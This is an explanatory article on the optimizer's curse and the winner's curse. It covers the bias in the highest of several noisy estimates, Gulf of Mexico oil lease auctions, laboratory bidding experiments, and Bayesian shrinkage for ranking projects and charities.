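# The optimizer's curse and the winner's curse: why the best-looking option disappoints

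## Why the highest of several noisy estimates is too high

The optimizer's curse occurs when someone estimates the values of several options with some error and picks the one with the highest estimate. On average, that estimate is too high, even if each estimate taken alone is right on average. People who buy, fund or adopt the best-looking option therefore tend to get less than they expected. James Smith and Robert Winkler of Duke University named the effect in a 2006 paper on decision analysis. In auctions, it is called the winner's curse, since the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the prize most, and careful bidders bid lower to allow for it. A closely related effect in reinforcement learning, which trains programs by reward, is called maximization bias. The optimizer's curse also occurs in rankings of charities, in gene studies and in tests of machine-learning systems.

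The *true value* of an option is the average result it would give if it could be tried endlessly, which nobody observes directly. An *estimate* is a measured or calculated guess at the true value, and its *error* is the difference between the two. An estimate is *unbiased* if its errors average zero over repeated measurement, though any single estimate may be well off. In setting up the problem, Smith and Winkler compare an estimate to the result of a $50,000 consulting study, where working out the true value might cost millions (pages reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, 2019).

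Suppose two projects are each truly worth 10, and an appraiser values each at 9 or 11 with equal chance, so each appraisal is unbiased. If the two errors are independent, there are four equally likely pairs of figures: 9 and 9, 9 and 11, 11 and 9, 11 and 11. The higher figure is 9 in the first pair and 11 in the other three, so it averages 10.5. The extra 0.5 comes entirely from picking the higher figure, because a project is more likely to be picked when its error is positive.

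### The theorem and its proof

Write μ(i) for the true value of option i and V(i) for its estimate. The theorem states that if every estimate is unbiased, the highest estimate is on average at least as high as the highest true value:

E(max V) ≥ max μ

where E stands for the average over all the errors that might have occurred. The proof takes two lines. Let b be the option that is truly best. Whatever the errors turn out to be, the highest estimate is at least V(b), since V(b) is one of the candidates for highest. Now average both sides: V(b) averages μ(b), which is the highest true value.

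The same result also follows from the fact that the maximum is a convex function, which means that the maximum of an average is never more than the average of the maxima. In the appraisal example, the pairs (9, 11) and (11, 9) average to (10, 10), whose maximum is 10, while each pair has a maximum of 11. The general rule is Jensen's inequality, and *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) uses it to derive the bias in randomized experiments.

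*Estimating the Maximum Expected Value* (Van Hasselt, 2013) proves that the highest estimate equals the highest true value on average only if every truly best option has the highest estimate with probability one. If there is a single best option, its lead must be so large that no error can overturn it. If two options tie for best, their estimates must always be equal. Independent normal errors (the bell curve) never meet this condition, because a normal error can be of any size. The highest estimate is never too low on average as long as each error averages zero, whatever the errors' size or shape and however they are related to one another. There is no general remedy for the bias, because for most families of options no estimator of the highest true value is unbiased.

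### Three quantities in one example

Suppose option A has a true value of 1 and option B has a true value of 0. Each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1, so a typical error is as large as the gap between the true values.

A's estimate minus B's is normal, with mean 1 and standard deviation √2. A wins when this difference is positive, which happens 76% of the time, so the chosen option's true value averages 0.76. The winning estimate equals B's estimate plus the larger of this difference and zero. B's estimate averages 0. The larger of the difference and zero averages 0.76 + 0.44, where the second term is √2 times the height of the standard bell curve at 1/√2. The winning estimate therefore averages 1.20.

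There are now three numbers to compare: 1.20 on paper, 1.00 for the best option available, and 0.76 for the option chosen. The *maximization bias* is the expected amount by which the highest estimate exceeds the highest true value, 0.20. *Regret* is the true value of the best option minus that of the chosen one, 0.24 on average. The *optimizer's curse* is the expected amount by which the winning estimate exceeds the true value of the option it belongs to, 0.44, and it is the sum of the other two. With c for the chosen option and b for the best:

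V(c) − μ(c) = (V(c) − μ(b)) + (μ(b) − μ(c))

By the theorem, the first bracket is at least zero on average. The second is never negative, so the curse is also at least zero on average. Authors use different names for these quantities. Berman and colleagues call the curse the "selective" winner's curse and the maximization bias the "global" winner's curse, while Ben-Haim uses "regret" for the whole of V(c) − μ(c).

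The curse arises even when the choice is right, and in the example those cases account for half of it. The winner's estimate averages 1.29 against a true value of 1 when A wins, and 0.92 against a true value of 0 when B wins, which is rarer. Weighted by how often they happen, the two cases each add 0.22 to the average overestimate.

The mix changes with the gap between the two true values (the errors stay as they were):

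| Gap between true values | Maximization bias | Regret | Optimizer's curse |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 0.00 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.21 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.06 |

When the options are equally good, the highest estimate is most inflated, but regret, the value lost by choosing a worse option, is zero. Regret is largest when the options' true values differ by about one standard deviation of the noise, because mistakes are still common and the difference is large enough for them to matter.

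The optimizer's curse is easily confused with the maximization bias. Smith and Winkler (2006) tabulated the expected disappointment for three options with true values −Δ, 0 and Δ and identically distributed normal errors. In *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (2007), they raised the figure from 0.22 to 0.54 at Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 at Δ = 2, citing an error in their simulation model that they did not describe. The original figures are close to the maximization bias in the same set-up, so the simulation may well have subtracted the best true value instead of the true value of the chosen option. Ben-Haim's 2019 notes still contain the uncorrected column.

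### How large the excess can be

If n options have equal true value and independent normal errors, the chance that every estimate is below some level x is the chance that one estimate is below x, raised to the power n. The average of the highest estimate has no simple formula for general n, but it can be computed from these chances by numerical integration. The second column of the table below gives this average in units of the errors' standard deviation, from the look-up table in *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum*. The other two columns give the worst cases for errors of any shape with the same standard deviation.

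| Number of options | Normal, independent errors | Worst case, independent errors from one distribution | Worst case, any errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 1.41 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.13 | 1.73 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 2.06 | 3.00 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 2.69 | 3.87 |
| 30 | 2.04 | 3.78 | 5.39 |

The average overestimate is the figure in the normal column multiplied by the actual standard deviation. If three equally good projects have estimates with a standard deviation of about $10 million, the winner will look $8.5 million too good on average. The overestimate grows slowly after the first few options, from 2.51 standard deviations for 100 options to 2.75 for 200 and only 6.45 for ten billion. But having more options often means having less data on each, so each estimate is noisier. Van Hasselt simulated 100,000 website visitors spread evenly over 1,000 adverts, all with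 a true click rate of 50%. With 100 visitors per advert, the standard deviation of a measured click rate is 5 percentage points, and the best advert's measured rate came out more than 15 points too high.

More data on each option reduces the excess, because the standard deviation of an average falls with the square root of the number of measurements. Four times the data halves the excess when the options are equal and cuts it by more when they differ. In the example with true values 1 and 0, averaging four measurements of each option cuts the maximization bias from 0.20 to 0.025, regret from 0.24 to 0.079 and the curse from 0.44 to 0.104. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the maximization bias of an average score falls to zero as data accumulate if one option is truly best, and that differences between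 the true values can only reduce it.

Errors that the options share also reduce the excess. In the example of two projects worth 10, if both appraisals rest on one price forecast, they are either both 9 or both 11, so the higher figure averages 10. If the errors always point in opposite directions, one project always comes out at 11, and the excess doubles from 0.5 to 1. Smith and Winkler expected shared errors to be common in practice. For instance, rival plans for developing one oil field may all use the same estimate of the oil in place.

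There is a ceiling that holds for any errors at all. Let S be the sum of the estimates' variances (the variance is the average squared error). Aven proved in 1985 that the maximization bias of n unbiased estimates is at most

√( (n − 1)/n × S )

which comes to √(n − 1) standard deviations when all the errors are equally large. The argument looks first at a single occasion. Suppose the largest error lies a distance d above the average of the n errors. The other n − 1 deviations from that average must add up to −d, and the sum of their squares is smallest if they are all equal. So the squared deviations sum to at least d² + d²/(n − 1), and d is at most the square root of (n − 1)/n times their sum. Now average over occasions. The average of the errors is itself zero in the long run, so d averages the same as the largest error. The average of a square root is never more than the square root of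 the average, and squared deviations from the mean never sum to more than the squared errors, whose average total is S. Since the winning estimate cannot beat the best true value by more than the largest error, the ceiling follows.

Van Hasselt mistakenly thought that equal and independent options reach this ceiling. Arnold and Groeneveld (1979), in *Bounds on Expectations of Linear Systematic Statistics Based on Dependent Samples*, proved such bounds sharp for samples whose members may depend on one another, and contrasted this with the independent case. The errors that reach the ceiling raise the estimate of one randomly chosen option by n − 1 units and lower all the others by one unit. With two options, these are the errors in the pair of appraisals that always disagree.

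For independent errors, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) proved in *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* that the exact ceiling is lower by a factor of √2, at √((n − 1)/(2n) × S). Errors of unequal size can reach this ceiling. Suppose the appraiser knows for certain that one project is worth 10 and values the other at 9 or 11 as before. The higher figure still averages 10.5, as it does with two uncertain appraisals, but the total variance is half as large.

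Both ceilings are loose for real data. Viakhirev and colleagues ran the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in eight configurations of prompt and sampling settings on 4,000 MMLU-Pro test questions and treated each configuration's accuracy on all 4,000 as its true accuracy. They scored all eight on 64 of those questions drawn at random, kept the winner, and repeated this 20,000 times. The winning score averaged 3.09 percentage points above the best configuration's true accuracy, a maximization bias well below the ceiling of 14.86 for positively correlated errors. Regret was 0.44 points, so the optimizer's curse was 3.53 points. When each configuration got its own 8 questions, the maximization bias rose to 18.87 points and regret to 2.54. Part of the increase comes from scoring each configuration on fewer questions. The rest comes from no longer sharing questions, since a hard shared batch lowers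 every score together and has little effect on the comparison.

### When the highest estimate is still the right choice

The option with the highest estimate may still be the best choice even if it turns out worse than predicted. In *The optimizer's curse*, Gelman (2026) discusses decision trees and attributes the problem to the optimistic estimate of value, not to the decision.

In the two-option example, suppose the chooser knows that one option is worth 1 and the other 0, but not which is which. If the first estimate is x and the second is y, the odds that the first option is better are e^(x − y) to 1. A lead of 0.5 gives odds of about 1.6 to 1, and a lead of 2 gives about 7.4 to 1. The option with the higher estimate is therefore always more likely to be the better one, however inflated its estimate. Choosing it is right 76% of the time, and no other rule does better on the same data.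 Berman and colleagues likewise recommend using the uncorrected averages to pick a treatment whenever the treatments differ, because that method uses all the data to find the winner.

This argument assumes that the errors are equal in size and that there is no prior reason to favour one option. Suppose one option is worth 1 and its estimate is exact, while ten others are worth 0 and their estimates have errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the ten noisy estimates averages 1.54 and exceeds 1 in 82% of cases, so choosing the highest estimate usually means choosing a worthless option. A chooser who knows how noisy each estimate is should discount the noisier ones more, which changes the ranking as well as the estimates.

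### An expected maximum that is real

The expected maximum of random draws can be a real average payoff. Suppose the draws in the example are payoffs instead of estimates: A pays 1 on average, B pays 0 on average, and both vary from day to day with a standard deviation of 1. Someone who must commit in advance should take A and will get 1.00 on average, the maximum of the expected values. Someone who sees both payoffs each day before choosing will get 1.20 on average, the expected maximum. The extra 0.20 comes from being able to switch. De la Pena and colleagues interpret their "selection premium" as this kind of gain, from choosing after the next observation instead of committing to the current leader. They show that the premium is largest when the options are tied.

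The arithmetic is the same for estimates, but the chooser doesn't receive the 1.20. The chooser picks one of two options by its estimate and receives that option's true value. An analyst who plugs the highest estimate into a plan at each decision point is assuming that the choice will be made after the true values are known, when it will actually be based on estimates. Gelman's decision trees repeat this problem at every decision, because they take the maximum there and then average over the branches, and the order of those two operations affects the result.

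### Regression to the mean

When people select something because its measurement was extreme, the next measurement tends to be less extreme. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) includes second dates that are less exciting than the first in its list of everyday disappointments. People go on a second date only if the first went well, and it went well partly because of luck.

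The optimizer's curse is the same effect, seen only in the top-ranked option. Suppose someone measures A and B again after the choice, with fresh errors. The winner's average estimate falls by 0.44, from 1.20 to 0.76, and the loser's rises by the same amount, from −0.20 to 0.24, although neither option has changed. People usually notice only the fall, because they seldom remeasure the option they rejected.

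The second measurement of each option centres on that option's true value, not the group's average. How far to mark down a winner therefore depends on how much of the spread between the estimates comes from real differences and how much from error. A Bayesian correction estimates these two shares.

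## Bidding for offshore oil leases

In the early 1960s the Atlantic Refining Company won almost every lease it bid on at a sale of oil leases in the Gulf of Mexico, and the cost strained its budget for a couple of years. Its managers asked the research department how to avoid overbidding again. Ed Capen, who took over the work in 1965, later described the episode to AAPG Explorer, a magazine for petroleum geologists. In 1971, after the company had become Atlantic Richfield, Capen and his colleagues Bob Clapp and Bill Campbell published the company's answer in a paper that introduced the term "winner's curse".

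The United States government sells drilling rights on offshore tracts of about 5,000 acres. Before a sale, companies may run seismic surveys but not drill on the tract. Companies submit sealed bids, and the highest bidder pays what it bid. In the sales of the 1950s and 1960s, the government also took one-sixth of the revenue from any oil or gas. Hendricks, Porter and Tan (2003), in *Bidding Rings and the Winner's Curse*, describe how several companies often shared the cost of one survey and read the data so differently that they picked out different tracts.

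Capen, Clapp and Campbell estimated that since 1950 the industry had earned less in the Gulf than it would have at a local credit union. They also showed how widely bids varied, and Thaler (1988) reproduces their figures in *The Winner's Curse*. The highest serious bid on a tract was commonly 5 to 10 times the lowest, and sometimes 100 times. At the 1969 sale on Alaska's North Slope, the winning bids totaled $900 million and the second-highest bids only $370 million. The winner bid at least twice as much as the runner-up on 77% of the tracts and at least four times as much on 26%.

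These gaps show that companies with similar data reached very different valuations, which is the condition for a large winner's curse. As Thaler notes, they don't prove that anyone bid foolishly. A company may enter a very low bid in the hope that nobody else will bid.

### A tract worth the same to everyone

A tract holds the same oil whoever drills it, so it is worth roughly the same to every company. Economists call such a sale a *common-value auction*, as opposed to a *private-value auction*, in which each bidder knows what the prize is worth to itself and these values differ. The highest estimate is most inflated when all the companies are estimating the same true value, as they are here.

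Suppose the tract is worth v, and each of N companies makes an independent estimate that is equally likely to fall anywhere from v − e to v + e. The N estimates cut this range, which is 2e wide, into N + 1 gaps. The gaps have the same average length, 2e/(N + 1). (To see why, drop N + 1 points at random on a circle and cut it open at one of them. No gap differs from the others.) The highest estimate lies one gap below the top of the range, so on average it equals

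v + e − 2e/(N + 1) = v + e(N − 1)/(N + 1)

The overestimate is a third of e with two companies, three-quarters of e with seven, and nearly all of e with fifty.

A company knows its own estimate, x, but not the tract's value, v. If it has no other information, x is its best guess at v. However, its bid matters only if it wins. If all the companies turn their estimates into bids in the same way, it wins only when x is the highest estimate, and in those cases the tract is worth x − e(N − 1)/(N + 1) on average. The company should base its bid on this lower figure, even though it doesn't yet know whether it will win.

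The table shows what happens if e is $12 million and every company subtracts the same discount from its estimate. All figures are averages in millions of dollars.

| Companies | Excess of the highest estimate | Winner's profit, discount of 6 | Winner's profit, discount of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |
| 3 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 7.2 | −1.2 | 4.8 |
| 7 | 9.0 | −3.0 | 3.0 |
| 50 | 11.5 | −5.5 | 0.5 |

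A discount of 6 makes money against one rival, breaks even against two and loses money against more. A company that did well with this discount in sales with few bidders will therefore lose money if it keeps using it in crowded ones. Capen and colleagues joked that a bidder who might feel fine about beating two or three others should feel ill about beating fifty.

A discount of 12 never loses money, because the tract is worth at least x − e. It is also the best reply to any number of rivals who use the same discount, as long as the estimate isn't near the limits of what any tract could be worth. Thaler explains that extra rivals have two opposing effects on a company's best bid. The company must bid more to win, but winning is stronger evidence that its estimate was too high. With errors of this shape the two effects cancel, so as rivals are added the discount stays at e and the winner's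 average profit, 2e/(N + 1), shrinks. With other errors the effects may not cancel, and companies may have to bid less as rivals are added.

Rational bidders make no loss on average, because a company that values tracts correctly can stay out of any auction in which it expects to lose money. They still drill dry wells, and the winner's estimate is still too high by the same amount as before, but the winner has already allowed for that in its bid. Thaler separates two meanings of the winner's curse. In one, the winner pays more than the tract is worth. In the other, the tract is worth less than the winner's experts estimated, and the company may still make a profit, though a smaller one than it expected. *On Competitive Bidding* (1975) tested the claim of Capen and colleagues in a formal model and found that it holds much more generally than they had stated.

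Errors in oil estimates are too large and lopsided for bidders to correct by subtracting a fixed dollar amount. Atlantic's researchers modeled the estimates with a lognormal distribution, in which an estimate is as likely to be twice the typical figure as half of it. After simulating the bidding 20,000 times, they advised bidding about 30% of the estimated value, adjusted for competition and uncertainty.

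A correction like this works only if the company makes it once. In an early attempt, Atlantic's geologists lowered their odds of finding oil, its geophysicists reduced their estimates of the targets' size, and Campbell cut the bids by about another 30%. None of them knew about the others' cuts, and the company bought nothing. Kagel (2003), in *Common Value Auctions and the Winner's Curse*, describes the opposite problem at another oil company. Its bidding department began to mark down the geologists' values and won very few leases, so the geologists, who wanted to drill, raised their estimates.

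### What the leases earned

Walter Mead, Asbjorn Moseidjord and Philip Sorensen studied 1,223 Gulf leases that the government issued between 1954 and 1969. As Thaler reports their results, 62% of the leases were dry, another 16% produced something but lost money, and only 22% were profitable. Discounting later income at 12.5% a year, they found an average loss of $192,128 per lease. The companies lost money on average even though the price of crude rose from $3 to $35 a barrel between 1970 and 1981, which no bidder could have foreseen.

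Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau (1987), in *Information, Returns, and Bidding Behavior in OCS Auctions*, studied 1,200 leases on the Outer Continental Shelf (OCS), the federal seabed, from the same years. They found an average profit of $1.63 million per lease, in 1972 dollars. Leaving out later price rises lowered this figure, but discounting at only 5% a year after inflation raised it. The discount rate matters a great deal because companies pay for a lease at once and may pump oil for decades. A dollar received after ten years counts for 61 cents at 5%, but 31 cents at the 12.5% used by Mead and colleagues. Part of that difference is inflation, since Mead and colleagues did not adjust their dollars for it. The profit figure also leaves out surveys and overheads. Whether the industry as a whole lost money therefore depends on the accounting.

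Comparing the tracts a company won with all the tracts it bid on avoids much of this difficulty. Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau worked out what each company would have earned if it had won every tract it bid on, at the price it offered. The average was $3.76 million per bid, more than twice the $1.63 million that companies earned on the tracts they won. Almost every company did worse on the tracts it won than it would have done across all its bids. Some of this gap would arise even without a common value, if companies bid more aggressively for the tracts they valued most, but Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau thought it too large for that explanation.

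They then multiplied all of a company's bids by a constant, left its rivals' bids unchanged, and tried constants from 0 to 2 in steps of 0.05 to find the one that would have earned the company the most. If the best constant was 1, the company could not have gained by scaling its bids up or down. The table gives some of the results, with profits in millions of 1972 dollars.

| Company | Profit per tract won | Profit per tract if it had won every bid | Best multiplier |
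|---|---|---|---|
| Shell | 3.25 | 5.09 | 0.85 |
| Standard Oil of California | 1.57 | 5.76 | 0.30 |
| Gulf | 4.52 | 4.64 | 0.75 |
| Tenneco | 4.90 | 5.97 | 1.00 |
| Forest | −0.17 | 3.81 | 1.10 |
| Phillips | −2.76 | 2.56 | 0.00 |
| Texaco | −8.50 | −1.18 | 0.15 |

Of the 18 companies and bidding groups, 12 had a best multiplier below 1. The median of the 18 published values is 0.80, though Thaler's summary gives 0.68. Texaco would have lost money even if it had won every tract it bid on, so its valuations were too high in general, not only on the tracts it won. Forest seems to have been unlucky, since it bid close to the best level and still lost money.

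The multipliers are also subject to the optimizer's curse. Each one is the best of about 40 settings, picked after the results were known, and for a few companies the best setting depended on one or two tracts. The extra profit at that setting therefore overstates what a company could have expected to gain by changing its bids in advance. Still, if the multipliers differed from 1 only by luck, about as many should have been above 1 as below it, and only 5 of the 18 were above.

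Profits also fell as the number of bidders rose, and were negative on tracts with seven or more bidders. This would happen if companies failed to allow for the curse, but Hendricks, Porter and Boudreau considered another explanation more plausible. A company had to choose its bid without knowing how many rivals were seriously studying the tract. If it allowed for the usual number, its discount would be too small on tracts that attracted many rivals and too large on those that attracted few. Profits would then fall with the number of bidders, and could turn negative on the most crowded tracts, even if every company bid correctly given the information it had.

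Companies can also differ in what they know. A company that has found oil on one tract has drilling results that its rivals lack when they bid on the tracts next to it. When an outsider wins one of these neighbouring tracts, the better-informed company has usually bid less or not bid at all. Companies that already held an adjacent lease kept 42% of the value left after drilling costs on such tracts, and outsiders kept 6%. The outsiders' average profit was about zero, because they lost money on tracts that drew only one or two bids and made it back on others.

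### Coin jars and construction managers

Researchers can't see what an oil company knew when it bid, but in a laboratory they can choose the true value and control what each bidder learns. Max Bazerman and William Samuelson ran the first such test, which Thaler and Kagel both describe, with business students at Boston University. They auctioned jars of coins or paper clips, each jar worth $8 (800 pennies, for instance, or 200 large paper clips at 4 cents each). Over 48 auctions, the students' average guess was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01, so the winners lost $2.01 on average. A few very high bids account for much of the loss. The students also weren't told the results between auctions, so the test shows only how beginners bid.

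Kagel and Dan Levin drew a true value at random, gave each bidder a private estimate within a known distance of it, and published all the bids and estimates after each round so that bidders could learn from them. Beginners still lost an average of $2.57 per auction over their first nine auctions. They would instead have earned an average of $1.90 if each had bid as well as possible given the others' bids. About 40% of them ran out of money and had to stop.

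Bidders who had been through at least one earlier series of auctions did better in small groups than in large ones. With three or four bidders, they earned $4.32 per auction, compared with a theoretical profit of $7.48. With six or seven, they lost $0.54 per auction, compared with a theoretical profit of $4.82. They bid higher when they faced more rivals. Kagel concludes that they had learned how much to discount in one setting but not why.

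A further test was to announce the lowest private estimate, which in theory should raise the price. Each bidder bids as if its own estimate were the highest, since it expects to win only in that case. For most bidders this assumption is wrong, and the announcement tends to show them that the prize is worth more than they had allowed for, so they bid more. The bidder with the highest estimate then has to bid more as well. In small groups the announcement did raise the seller's income. In large groups it cut income by $1.79 per auction, because it corrected the most optimistic bidders' overestimates, which had favoured the seller.

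Robert Hansen and John Lott argued that the overbidding could be rational, because a student could lose no more than the starting balance. Kagel and Levin replied that 48 of their 50 bidders always had at least $4.50 left, which in their simulations was enough to make reckless bidding unprofitable. Limited losses should also encourage overbidding more in small groups, where a high bid is more likely to win, but the worst overbidding was in large groups. Later experiments that removed the limit, for example by giving bidders a steady income from other auctions, still produced the winner's curse.

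Douglas Dyer, Kagel and Levin then recruited managers of construction firms, who bid for contracts as part of their job. In these auctions the lowest bid wins, so the winner tends to be whoever underestimated the cost most. The managers lost money just as students did. If they bid that way at work, their firms would soon go bankrupt. The researchers suggested that managers rely on rules of thumb for familiar kinds of jobs, which don't help in an abstract auction.

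The winner's curse can also affect a buyer who has no rivals. In a problem devised by Samuelson and Bazerman, a buyer makes one offer for a company whose shares are worth between $0 and $100 to the present owner, with all values equally likely. The shares are worth 50% more to the buyer. The owner knows their value and accepts any offer that is at least as high. The average value is $50 to the owner and $75 to the buyer, so most people offer between $50 and $75. But if the owner accepts an offer of B, the shares are worth at most B to the owner. On average they are worth B/2 to the owner and 3B/4 to the buyer. An accepted offer therefore loses a quarter of its price on average, and the best choice is to offer nothing. In a later study, 69 business students played this game 20 times for money, with feedback after each round, and only 5 learned to offer a dollar or less.

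Bidders in laboratory auctions eventually learned, partly because the worst ones went bankrupt. Kagel reports that after several series, bidders rarely bid more than the item was worth on average given that they had won. They made profits, though smaller than they could have been in theory. Auctions with rising prices also help, since bidders can see when others drop out. In auctions with seven beginners whose estimates could be off by up to $12, the average loss was $3.75 with sealed bids and $1.80 with rising prices. Partly for this reason, governments have sold radio frequencies by rising-price auction.

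Oil companies probably learn more slowly than this. Capen said that five to ten years often pass before the results of a lease are known, and by then the managers responsible have moved on.

### A second look at the Gulf

Hendricks, Pinkse and Porter (2003) studied the Gulf leases again in *Empirical Implications of Equilibrium Bidding in First-Price, Symmetric, Common Value Auctions*, using a better measure of competition. They counted the large companies that had bid on or near each tract. A company could roughly know this number in advance, because oil scouts watch which rivals are surveying an area.

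For each size of bid, they compared the average value of all tracts that received such a bid with the average value of the tracts won with one. The tracts won were worth less on average at every bid size. The average difference, in 1982 dollars, was $2.73 million where there were up to six potential bidders and $6.13 million where there were more. The theory predicts a larger difference where there are more potential bidders.

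Most large companies had allowed for the winner's curse. They bid about a third of what the tracts they won were worth on average, and their profit per tract was about the same in crowded and quiet areas. This supports the 1987 explanation that the losses came from tracts that drew more rivals than anyone had expected. A model in which companies ignore the fact that winning suggests they overestimated a tract did not fit the data for either group of tracts. But Texaco overbid even before allowing for the curse, and in the quieter areas companies that bid more than about $1 million seem to have overestimated what the tracts were worth.

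The comparison does not settle whether the tracts had a common value, since the same gap could appear if companies valued a tract differently because their costs differed. As evidence against this explanation, the study notes that a survey and a first well cost only one or two million dollars, while the top two bids on a tract typically differed by about three million. Bidders also know things about a tract that researchers don't, which can make bids rise and fall together for reasons unrelated to the curse. *Common Values, Unobserved Heterogeneity, and Endogenous Entry* (Compiani, Haile and Sant'Anna, 2020) describes this problem and develops a statistical method that allows for it.

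Companies could have avoided much of the curse by pooling their estimates, and until late 1975 the law let any of them bid jointly. Yet the twelve largest bidders made only 18.6% of their bids in partnership with one another. Hendricks, Porter and Tan suggest that the company with the most optimistic estimate had the least to gain from a joint bid, because it would pay the government only a little less but would have to share the tract with partners who valued it less. Joint bids were rare on tracts with fewer than five potential bidders. Those tracts were the most likely to be dry, so pooling information would have helped most there.

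### Selection by rivals

A bidder sees only its own estimate, though whether it wins also depends on its rivals' estimates, whereas someone choosing among several projects can see all the estimates and how many there are. A company can therefore suffer the winner's curse even if it studies only one tract, and the size of the correction it needs depends on how many others have studied that tract. In the share-offer problem, a single seller does the selecting, and a buyer loses money even without rivals.

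A bidder can also correct for the curse by lowering its bid before the winner is chosen. When one person chooses among projects, subtracting the same amount from every estimate makes the forecast more accurate but changes neither the choice nor the result. If every company in an auction cuts its bid by the same proportion, the same company wins and pays less. When Atlantic debated whether to publish its method, its research chief called publication "legalized collusion", since everyone except the government would be better off. A company that cuts its bids alone wins fewer leases, which many managers disliked, but Capen recalled one sale in which lower bids saved Atlantic Richfield about $300 million.

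## Choosing investment projects and charities by estimated value

In *The optimizer's curse*, Smith and Winkler begin with an executive whose analysts recommend an innovative investment with a large expected profit. Their work looks fair to her, but the earlier projects they recommended were somewhat disappointing, and she wonders whether to trust the new figure. She is choosing from a list of projects that the analysts have valued with some error, with no rival bidders and no seller who knows more than she does.

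She can't learn much about the analysts from her records, because she sees results only for the projects she approved. She will find a shortfall in those projects even if the analysts' errors average zero across the whole list, and she may wrongly conclude that the analysts inflate their figures.

Other researchers had noticed such shortfalls before Smith and Winkler named the effect. In 1974 K. C. Brown published a two-page note in the *Journal of Finance* on the "apparent bias" of revenue estimates for capital investment projects. Ten years later Harrison and March introduced the term "postdecision surprise" for the difference between a decision's result and what the decision maker expected. Gelman recalls in his own *The optimizer's curse* that he, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu independently reached a result similar to Smith and Winkler's in their 2007 paper "Evaluation of multilevel decision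 trees". He suspects the title is one reason other researchers have cited the paper only three times in almost twenty years.

The table gives Smith and Winkler's corrected results for three projects with evenly spaced true values and independent normal errors. The spacing and the disappointment are both measured in standard deviations of the errors.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Expected disappointment | Chance of picking the best project |
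|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 0.4 | 0.78 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

If the forecast errors have a standard deviation of $10 million and the projects' true values are $10 million apart, the executive picks the best project 73% of the time. On average, she still gets $5.4 million less than forecast.

The curse also makes the analysis look more useful than it is. Smith and Winkler discuss the "value added" by a study, meaning the estimated value of the project it recommends minus that of the project the company would have chosen without it. Suppose the three projects are equally good and the company would have chosen the first one by default. The estimate for the first project is right on average, because the company's default didn't depend on it. The highest of the three estimates is $8.5 million too high on average, so the study seems to add an average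 of $8.5 million when it adds nothing.

Analysts run the same risk when they fit a model to past data, use it to choose a policy, and then use the same model to predict what the policy will achieve. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) describe this as a popular strategy known to overstate the benefits. They searched the recent literature for examples, collected a sample of 55 papers, and used refugee matching as their case study.

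### Weighing an estimate against a prior

Smith and Winkler recommend that the executive combine each estimate with what she would have believed without it, an approach they call "disciplined skepticism" in the abstract of *The optimizer's curse*. She expresses her earlier belief as a *prior*, a probability distribution for a project's true value before anyone has studied it. Bayes' rule combines the prior and the estimate into a new distribution, the *posterior*, whose average is the *posterior mean*.

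The calculation is short if both the prior and the errors are normal. Suppose the true values of such projects have mean m and variance τ², and the analysts' estimate V equals the true value μ plus an error with mean zero and variance σ².

Before the study, the relative probability of a true value μ is e raised to the power −(μ − m)²/(2τ²). If the true value is μ, the relative probability of getting the estimate V is e raised to the power −(V − μ)²/(2σ²). Bayes' rule multiplies the two, which adds the exponents. The result is e raised to minus one half of

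(μ − m)²/τ² + (V − μ)²/σ²

This sum is quadratic in μ, so the posterior is another normal curve, and its mean is the value of μ at which the sum is smallest. That is where the slope is zero:

(μ − m)/τ² = (V − μ)/σ²

Solving for μ gives a weighted average of the estimate and the prior mean:

posterior mean = wV + (1 − w)m, where w = 1/(1 + σ²/τ²)

The weight w is the share of the variance among estimates that comes from real differences between projects. If the errors are as large as the real differences, w is one half, and the executive should move each estimate halfway to the average. If the errors are tiny, w is close to 1, and she can take the estimates almost as they are. Statisticians call this movement toward the average *shrinkage*.

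The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you*, tried the formula on 30 imaginary charities. Each charity's true effect, in lives saved per million dollars, came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 100. The evaluator's errors had a standard deviation of 50, so the weight is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. In ten thousand runs without the correction, the median overestimate of the top charity was about 50 lives, or roughly 25% of its true effect. Theory predicts the same proportion, since the highest of 30 such estimates averages about 228 lives and the true effect of that charity averages 0.8 times as much, or about 183. With the correction, the evaluator was as likely to underestimate the top charity as to overestimate it.

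### Why ranking by posterior means removes the disappointment

An unbiased estimate is right on average over all the figures that the analysts might have produced for one project, while a posterior mean is right on average over all the projects for which they might have produced a given figure. The executive knows the figure but not the true value, so she needs the posterior mean.

Selection does no harm here. The full set of estimates determines all the posterior means, and so determines which project she chooses. Given those estimates, the true value of the chosen project averages exactly its posterior mean, by definition. Her expected surprise is therefore zero for every set of estimates, and so zero overall, however many projects she compares.

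*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* proves that a manager who picks the project with the highest posterior mean also chooses better, which Smith and Winkler did not address. For any given set of estimates, that project has, by definition, the highest average true value, so no other rule that uses the same estimates and prior can do better on average.

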